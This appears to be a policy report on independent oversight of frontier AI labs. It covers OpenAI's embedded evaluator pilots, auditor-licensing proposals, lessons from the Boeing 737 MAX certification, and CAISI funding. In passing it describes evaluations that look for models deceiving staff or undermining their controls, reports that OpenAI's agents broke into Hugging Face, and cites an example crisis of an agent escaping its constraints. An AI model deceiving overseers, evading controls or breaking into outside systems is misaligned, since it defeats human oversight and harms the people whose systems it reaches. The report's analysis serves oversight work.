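On 12 September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

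Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, many old transcripts and the company's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and desks, and Transluce takes no other payment.

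Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that remain internal. The second restriction defeats much of the purpose of working inside the company, because if the evaluators found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, Transluce could not publish the finding. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it belongs to the same organisation and has no public mandate.

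Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls placed on them. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

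Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual condition in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or gossip published as fact. But outsiders also pick up tacit knowledge through conversation, so what evaluators can learn only by being there may be the hardest for them to report. However, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

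OpenAI intends METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point, though the work may well make the models safer.

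The evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow software companies the same time, because an attacker could use an early report. But a delay without a fixed limit could also keep bad findings from the public until after a launch. The pilots will also end soon. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating the next assessment with the company.

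### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and in October Anthropic likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits the daily work. Large American banks have had examiners in their offices for decades. By attending meetings and reading internal records, examiners learn which reports to trust and whom to ask, which they couldn't learn from quarterly filings.

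Outside evaluators at AI labs lack the legal authority that bank examiners have. Congress gave examiners the right to see a bank's records and question its staff, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives. The bank can't choose the individual examiners or send them away. By contrast, METR can ask Anthropic for a document, and if Anthropic refuses, METR can publish the refusal and leave.

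Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Ties that close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

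Gyges is right about authority, but goes too far in treating METR's work as worthless. METR has twice published disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports, and a company that wanted only praise could have chosen a less critical evaluator. But METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, and only readers with power of their own, such as a legislature or a large customer, can act on its findings.

Bank examiners also have weaknesses. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings open against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had the access, expertise and legal powers to act but moved too slowly, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Bank examiners also normally keep their findings secret, whereas METR publishes at least its conclusions. The ideal arrangement for AI would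 probably combine an examiner's powers with METR's practice of publishing.

A bank has to accept an official supervisor, whereas Anthropic had no duty to admit any evaluator and chose Accenture itself. Anthropic also pays Accenture, but this is a smaller difference than it seems, because many American banks pay fees to the agencies that examine them. Banks also have some choice of agency, because they can change supervisors by changing their type of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

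### Who should choose the evaluator?

Several proposals would make private experts answer to the government, so that it could use the knowledge of experts it does not employ. The proposals differ most in how much freedom they give a lab to choose its own examiner.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the oldest of these proposals in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They suggest that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every lab would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. As a safeguard, the government would monitor the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

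This would work well for a product such as self-driving cars, where a government can count accidents per million miles and see within a year or so whether a private regulator is too lenient. It suits frontier AI less well. A regulator could let its clients take a 1% annual risk of a catastrophe and have a perfect record for decades. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would be

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

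The government would instead have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires some of the technical skill that the proposal was meant to let it do without. If labs had to report near misses such as July's break-in, those reports would help the government judge the regulators.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that a government body should license private organisations to write standards and audit labs against them. Labs could choose whether to take part. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the lab had been reckless or deceitful. The government body would review the private organisations regularly and could take away the licence of any that ignored a lab's failures.

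Under Ball's plan, labs would also choose their own auditors, and they would have reason to prefer lenient ones, because any auditor would give them the same protection from lawsuits. The risk of losing its licence gives an auditor a reason to be strict. But there are so few frontier labs that each is an important customer. An auditor that earned equal amounts from five labs would lose a fifth of its income if one left over a strict audit. The plan therefore depends on a government body to notice lax auditing, and it would take away the lawsuits that might otherwise expose it.

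The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) deals with the problem most directly. In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies and assign auditors to labs. A lab therefore could not reward a friendly auditor with more work or punish a strict one.

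An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that auditors report much more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about half of 473 factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose work was checked by repeat measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, although their technical skill had not changed, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It is also far easier for a second inspector to repeat a smoke measurement than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

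Labs would opt in to the clearinghouse's fees, so the most careless lab could stay out unless a law or its customers pushed it to join. The clearinghouse would also be under government oversight, even though part of the argument for private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. An administration that removed the head of CAISI after four days could also pressure whoever assigned the auditors. A published lottery among accredited auditors would be harder to manipulate than an official's choice.

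All three plans still need civil servants who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Judging evaluators is easier than evaluating a frontier model from scratch, particularly if officials copy the Gujarat method and repeat a small random sample of each auditor's tests. CAISI's 30 or so people could plausibly check evaluators this way for the five American labs it covers.

### One small pool of people

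Evaluators, labs and governments recruit many of the same specialists. Paul Christiano's career links OpenAI, METR and CAISI, and Hjalmar Wijk belongs to both METR and the EU's scientific panel. METR also partners with AISI and gives the AI Office technical help. A government that asks for a second opinion on METR's work may find that its advisers have worked with METR, share its assumptions, or learned to evaluate models there.

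The small number of qualified evaluators is also a practical problem. Putting six evaluators into each of the five American labs would take 30 people, as many as CAISI employs. Assigning auditors at random would also require several qualified teams to choose from, and at present perhaps a handful of organisations could do the work. EconoTimes cites a warning from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that access is of limited use without expert evaluators and repeatable tests.

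Money is less of an obstacle for the nonprofits than for governments. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, nearly five times CAISI's budget for the whole year, and it can offer salaries that no civil service would. Those salaries may draw people away from CAISI and AISI, but they may also attract people who would never have accepted a government salary, and keep them out of the labs. The labs can still outbid METR. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

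More evaluators would also mean more people holding the labs' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them use public models at METR's expense, and that others tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses. The risk of a leak is lower when evaluators work on the lab's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

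Embedding also trains evaluators, so the pool can grow. An evaluator who spends months among a lab's researchers learns things she could not have learned from documents, without taking a salary or shares from the lab, and she can teach them to her colleagues. Governments could place their own staff in the teams for this purpose. If CAISI put one tester into a team at each of the five labs, about a sixth of its staff would be away during the placements, but all five would return having seen how the labs work.

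## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the people who check a new American aircraft on the government's behalf work for the company that built it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve every new design, has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because they know their aircraft better than the agency's staff do, and because the agency has too few specialists to do all the checking. The FAA, a regulator with full legal powers, was putting a moderate version of the expertise argument into practice. This arrangement seemed to work well until two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

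### Employees who act for the regulator

Boeing employees did some of the checking on the 707 in the 1950s, and a 1958 law let the FAA appoint private citizens to act on its behalf, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020). For a long time the FAA appointed individual engineers, each with an adviser at the agency. Later it also began to authorise whole departments inside companies. Under this arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, the company runs the department and the FAA supervises it.

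By 2020 the FAA had about 7,500 delegates and only about 1,340 staff in its own certification service. According to the special committee, the FAA relies on delegates so heavily because it could not do all the work itself without a long backlog, and because engineers who leave industry for the agency gradually lose touch with the newest technology. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to move towards using delegation as fully as possible. Delegates may not approve unproven technology or exemptions from the rules, which the FAA has to judge itself.

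Boeing's department had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff, The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* notes. On the review's figures, each FAA engineer had

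1,500 ÷ 24 ≈ 63

The FAA's Boeing office had to oversee the company's delegates and check the work the FAA had kept for itself. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job.

### How one piece of software got through

The MAX is the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. Its new engines and other changes affected how it handled, and it risked breaking the FAA's rules in some high-speed turns. To prevent this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

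Boeing applied in 2012 to have the MAX approved as a new version of the existing 737. The FAA therefore had to examine only what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected. The two organisations divided the work into 93 plans. The FAA initially kept 58 and gave Boeing 35, then handed over more as its confidence in the design grew.

MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing presented it as a modification of an older system, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA depends on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one, according to Gates (2021), *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*. The special committee reproduces a list of 12 significant changes, in which MCAS falls somewhere under "System revisions".

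**The safety calculation.** Boeing had to show that the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than 1 in 10 million. To get there, it multiplied the chance that the system would fail by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain unusual part of its flying range at the time. The system itself therefore needed a failure rate of only

10^−7 ÷ 10^−3 = 10^−4,

or 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that this was not a standard way to meet the rule. Both aircraft later crashed within minutes of ordinary takeoffs.

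Boeing also assumed that a pilot would recognise a malfunction within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The review found no studies to support the figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

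Test flights showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably when close to a stall, which is when the wings are about to lose lift. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down, but sent the FAA no documents about the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

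The documents that the FAA did receive described MCAS in fragments, and some still covered only the high-speed version. The agency got a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the summary left out the important assumptions behind the analysis. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself but late in the process delegated the final approval to Boeing. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the software.

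MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed the sensor from earlier 737s, so the rules did not require anyone to re-examine it, even though new software acted on its readings.

On 29 October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after this crash, and some of them saw for the first time how all of it worked. The agency ordered new instructions for pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days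 later.

### What Boeing's own experts knew

Some people at Boeing understood the danger. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not tell the FAA, and its safety assessment kept the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

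Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. The House committee describes the record of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that Lion Air wanted its pilots to have simulator training before they flew the MAX, but Boeing talked the airline out of it.

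The knowledge did not reliably reach decision-makers inside Boeing either. The House committee found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that nobody had listened to line engineers with the relevant expertise during certification. A firm can employ the best experts and still decide without them, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when its on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

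The Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's delegates were supposed to put the agency's interests first, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs that they worked under undue pressure. Delegates with a concern had to try to settle it within their Boeing department before going to the FAA's specialists. They could call the agency to clarify a technical method, but then had to give their department a summary of the conversation. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the arrangement did not make delegates independent enough.

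Boeing's secrecy was only part of the problem. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version of MCAS, and the agency conceded it had communicated poorly with Boeing and internally. Some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the MAX. The House committee went further and called the FAA's relationship with Boeing "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Democratic staff wrote that report, and the inspector general used milder language, but both describe an agency that did not understand what it had approved.

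The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA staff would probably have asked for a special analysis if they had known the details of MCAS, because it used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not been written for. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control with which pilots raise and lower the nose. The reviewers wrote this after the crashes, when the flaw looked more obvious than it had in 2016. Still, an ordinary certification engineer could have asked about the stabiliser without being able to design the software.

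### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. These systems include software that can act without a command from the pilot. The FAA has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

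It lets the FAA impose larger fines on companies that pressure delegates, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had paid $1.21 million, about 11 minutes of its 2020 revenue, to settle two cases involving such pressure.

The law also required an expert panel on delegation, which made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft, under which the sensor had not been reexamined.

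The FAA also took some certification work back from Boeing, but not the design review that had failed with MCAS. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, while a type certificate approves the design itself. Inspecting each finished aircraft can catch a loose bolt, but it could not have caught MCAS, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design.

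Production problems continued in January 2024, when a panel blew off a MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production at 38 a month. That October the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) reported that FAA managers had asked to give Boeing's department more delegated powers without knowing that their own agency was investigating complaints of undue pressure there. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to give authority back, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

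The FAA eventually found a sensible test. From September 2025, it and Boeing made the final checks in alternate weeks. The two sets of inspectors reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency let Boeing certify all its MAX and 787 aircraft again, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month (Funk, 2026). The comparison resembles the repeat measurements that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing results, so its delegates may be less careful now that the comparison is over.

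Design approval has become slower. The FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737-10, in October 2026, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). Under the 2020 law, aircraft approved after December 2022 would have needed a more modern crew-alerting system. Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in return for other safety improvements, so a large manufacturer could still get the rules changed even after 346 deaths.

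### The case for delegation

The special committee called the delegation system effective and warned that dismantling it could endanger the safety that aviation had achieved. American airline deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while the FAA was relying heavily on delegates. Canada and Europe also delegate certification work.

These figures make the system look somewhat better than it was. Two major crashes made 1996 an unusually bad year. The 2019 rate covers the twelve months in which both MAX aircraft crashed, but it excludes the 346 people who died in them because the airlines were foreign. With about a billion passengers a year, 0.6 per 100 million means roughly six deaths. The improvement is still real, since American airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. Better technology and training account for some of it, so nobody can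 say how much safer or less safe flying would have been if the FAA had done all the checking.

The argument from cost is harder to dismiss. Replacing every delegate with a civil servant would have meant a certification service of

(7,500 + 1,340) ÷ 1,340 ≈ 6.6

times its size, or somewhat less if many delegates work for the FAA only part of the time. The government would also have had to hire most of these people from manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which was much more critical of the FAA, did not ask for this either. It accepted that extensive delegation can be safe with enough oversight, and wanted the agency to hire more experienced specialists and stay directly involved in safety-critical work. Keeping MCAS under review would have taken a handful of engineers.

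The special committee also pointed out that the FAA had kept the flight controls under its own review for several years. It said both organisations had followed the established process, and the inspector general agreed. The House committee answered that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. That seems right, and it means honest delegates alone would not have been enough.

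### How far the comparison with AI holds

Boeing's delegates checked the MAX against standards that the FAA had written, while frontier labs mostly check their models against their own frameworks. Aviation also has a mature engineering science, so a regulator can ask for a failure rate below 1 in 10 million and then dispute the calculation, but AI evaluators still lack settled methods. These differences make a lab's judgement harder to check than Boeing's was, but they also weaken the case for having officials judge safety instead. Even with a complete safety report, an AI official might not know what to look for, whereas an FAA engineer with the full MCAS file would have known.

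Aviation also differs from AI in its accident data. Airliners make millions of flights a year, and investigators can usually recover the recorders and establish what happened. After the second crash, regulators could see a pattern and ground the fleet. Misuse of a model may be hard to trace to the company that made it, and an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it has been copied. Boeing also faced a much clearer penalty for failure than most labs do, because everyone knew who had built the aircraft. Even so, a test pilot's warning did not reach the FAA, which suggests that reputation alone is a weak safeguard for AI.

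Labs also release new models every few months, whereas the FAA spent five years certifying the MAX. That would be too slow for AI, and the FAA still missed a change that Boeing made near the end of the process.

That late change is the easiest part of the story to apply to AI. The FAA judged MCAS on a weak early version, much as AISI's first tests of Claude Mythos Preview almost certainly missed the stronger version. The EU and California require AI developers to disclose information, but those requirements help only if they cover such changes. Rules could require a lab to tell its evaluators whenever a model becomes more capable or loses a safeguard after testing, and to wait while the evaluators decide whether to test it again. Neither step depends on settled standards or decades of accident data.

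## What it would cost to build government expertise, and how long it would take

The United States already has a testing centre, CAISI, with capable staff and little money, so most American plans would enlarge it instead of building a new one. The plans would cost between $20 million and $155 million a year, and even the largest sum is less than OpenAI spent in two days of 2025. A government that wants expertise can find the money, but it is harder to say how many specialists it would attract and whether they would arrive in time.

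### The Institute for Progress model

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a detailed estimate of CAISI's costs in May 2026. It listed the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, asked people at leading evaluation organisations what the work involves, and compared its staffing estimates with staffing at AISI and similar bodies. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests on new American and foreign models. An "equipped" one would cost $84 million and carry out every task on the list, including frequent testing and joint work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

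The model prices each member of staff at about $350,000 a year. It starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio taken from NIST's own budget. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that total another 10% for outside contractors and 8% for computing. The full cost per person is therefore about

$351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000.

Dividing the budgets by that figure gives about 57 people for the limited centre and 184 for the equipped one. Applied to CAISI's 2026 budget of $15 million, it gives 33 people, close to CAISI's actual number of staff, so the model's estimate of what its present staff cost seems realistic.

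IFP's assumption about how long tests last is much less convincing. Developing tests and standards is the most expensive kind of work in its plan, at $24.6 million a year, while running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. IFP expects that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", after which the engineers could move to other work. That seems unlikely given AISI's hacking tests, where models went from failing every expert-level challenge to passing most of them within about a year. A test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous, so CAISI would probably need most of those engineers permanently.

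IFP admits that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior specialists. Suppose CAISI paid 30 of its 184 people $500,000 each, near the top of METR's advertised range. The extra pay would be

30 × ($500,000 − $195,200) ≈ $9.1 million a year,

or about 11% of the equipped budget. Congress could afford that, but federal pay rules stand in the way, since even the highest rate on the government's executive scale was only about $250,000 in 2025.

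The computing share is about $5.7 million a year. Based on AISI's figures, one full hacking evaluation costs about $23,000. If a thorough assessment of a model, covering biology and safeguards as well, costs ten times as much, the budget would pay for about 25 a year, which is probably enough for five American labs and the leading Chinese ones. If it costs a hundred times as much, the budget would pay for two.

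IFP also argues that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its budget to it as Britain does. That figure looks too high. US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year, about four times British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, so matching AISI's £66 million in proportion would cost nearer $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Either way, the comparison is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a model costs the same to test whatever the size of the country.

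The administration could pay for the equipped centre without waiting for Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders have considerable freedom in how they spend roughly 70% of it. Taking the full $84 million from that portion would use about 11% of it and leave less for NIST's other laboratories.

### A secure site for the most sensitive tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the difference from IFP's plan comes from a computing site cut off from outside networks and able to resist a foreign state's hackers. The site needs this protection because some tests require a copy of the model's weights and some involve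 nuclear secrets, and an intruder might steal both.

The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000. Security would probably account for much of the cost. CAISI could delay building the site by testing most models on the labs' own computers, and the memo suggests borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department at first. But officials cannot run tests that contain weapons secrets on a private company's machines, so the government would eventually need secure computing somewhere.

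Money alone would not give the centre influence over government decisions, so the memo also proposes making its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. In June 2026 CAISI's head had no such position, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision about Fable.

### What Congress has offered

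The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027, almost exactly the cost of IFP's limited version. It prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Congress has considered both smaller and much larger amounts.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate law. The bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at executive pay rates but give it no regulatory power, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

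The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft he had written with the Democrat Lori Trahan. He then withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the limit on experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte said nobody could yet know how much money CAISI needed. Transformer gives a different reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

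The table applies IFP's cost per person to each sum, except for the Federation of American Scientists' plan, which gives its own staff numbers.

| Plan | Cost per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP, limited | $26 million | 57 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | 184 |
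| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 219 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus setup | 80–150 technical |

CAISI could shrink before it grows. A third of its 2026 budget came from a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. Without the loan, the $10 million that Congress provided would pay for about 22 people. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers turned in September to a stopgap bill that also extended the fund behind the loan. Stopgap bills usually hold agencies near the previous year's funding level, so an increase normally has to wait for a full spending law.

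### Licensing private auditors

Obernolte and Trahan put oversight of labs into a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed private auditor, give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and accept a report at least every six months. The audits would include models the lab uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

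Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that it would license auditors instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The government would still need its own experts. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and could license an auditor only after finding that "every element" of its plan was adequate. The bill provides no money for this work, and the fees labs pay would cover only a registration scheme.

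It would also require auditors to make a judgment that technical skill cannot settle, because it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The timetable is slow. If the bill became law in March 2027, the rules would be due around the end of August. If the government licensed the first auditor three months later, labs would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

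The bill sets no such delay for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. A temporary order would last up to 45 days, and to extend it the secretary would have to explain the factual basis in writing. The government could not use another law to restrict a model on the same grounds. Those rules would have made the Fable decision easier to judge. But the secretary would only have to consult the new under secretary, not follow the advice, so a politician could still overrule the experts.

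The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed it as pending in committee early that month. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

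Neither bill seems to have reached a vote of the full House by early December. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They may find more support next time. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on 19 November to push for bipartisan AI safety laws.

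### Borrowing experts in a crisis

In a November 2025 report, the Institute for Law & AI argues that permanent staff will never be enough. Employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably break federal pay limits. The people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, and nobody can predict which specialists a crisis will require. The institute therefore wants surge capacity, meaning arrangements made in advance for experts to join the government quickly. One of its example crises was an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks, and eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

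The government has three promising ways to bring in outsiders, each with a drawback. It can share the cost of a specialist with her employer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the law excludes for-profit companies, including the labs. It can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but they may not do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost sharing, so a lab researcher would probably take a large pay cut.

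All of these routes are slow. Hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret security clearance takes several more months, and the highest clearances take from six months to over a year. If the two processes ran one after the other, an expert who needed top clearance might start work nine to eighteen months after the crisis began. Many of the best people could not get a clearance because they are not American citizens, and past drug use could rule out others.

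The institute mainly proposes a national reserve of experts. The government would vet and clear them in advance, train them together, and protect their jobs while they served, as it does for military reservists. If each of 100 reservists cost $50,000 a year for training, clearance and a retainer, the reserve would cost $5 million a year, about as much as 11 permanent staff on IFP's figures.

**Conflicts of interest.** Many AI experts own shares or options in a lab, and federal rules can require them to sell before they work on a matter that affects it. Few would do that for a job lasting a few weeks, and restrictions on what they may do afterwards put off others. The institute would make reservists "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days in a year and face some lighter ethics rules. An OpenAI shareholder still should not investigate OpenAI, and an Anthropic shareholder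 might profit from a harsh finding against it. But if the government recorded each reservist's holdings in advance, it could know within an hour who was free to work on an incident at a particular lab.

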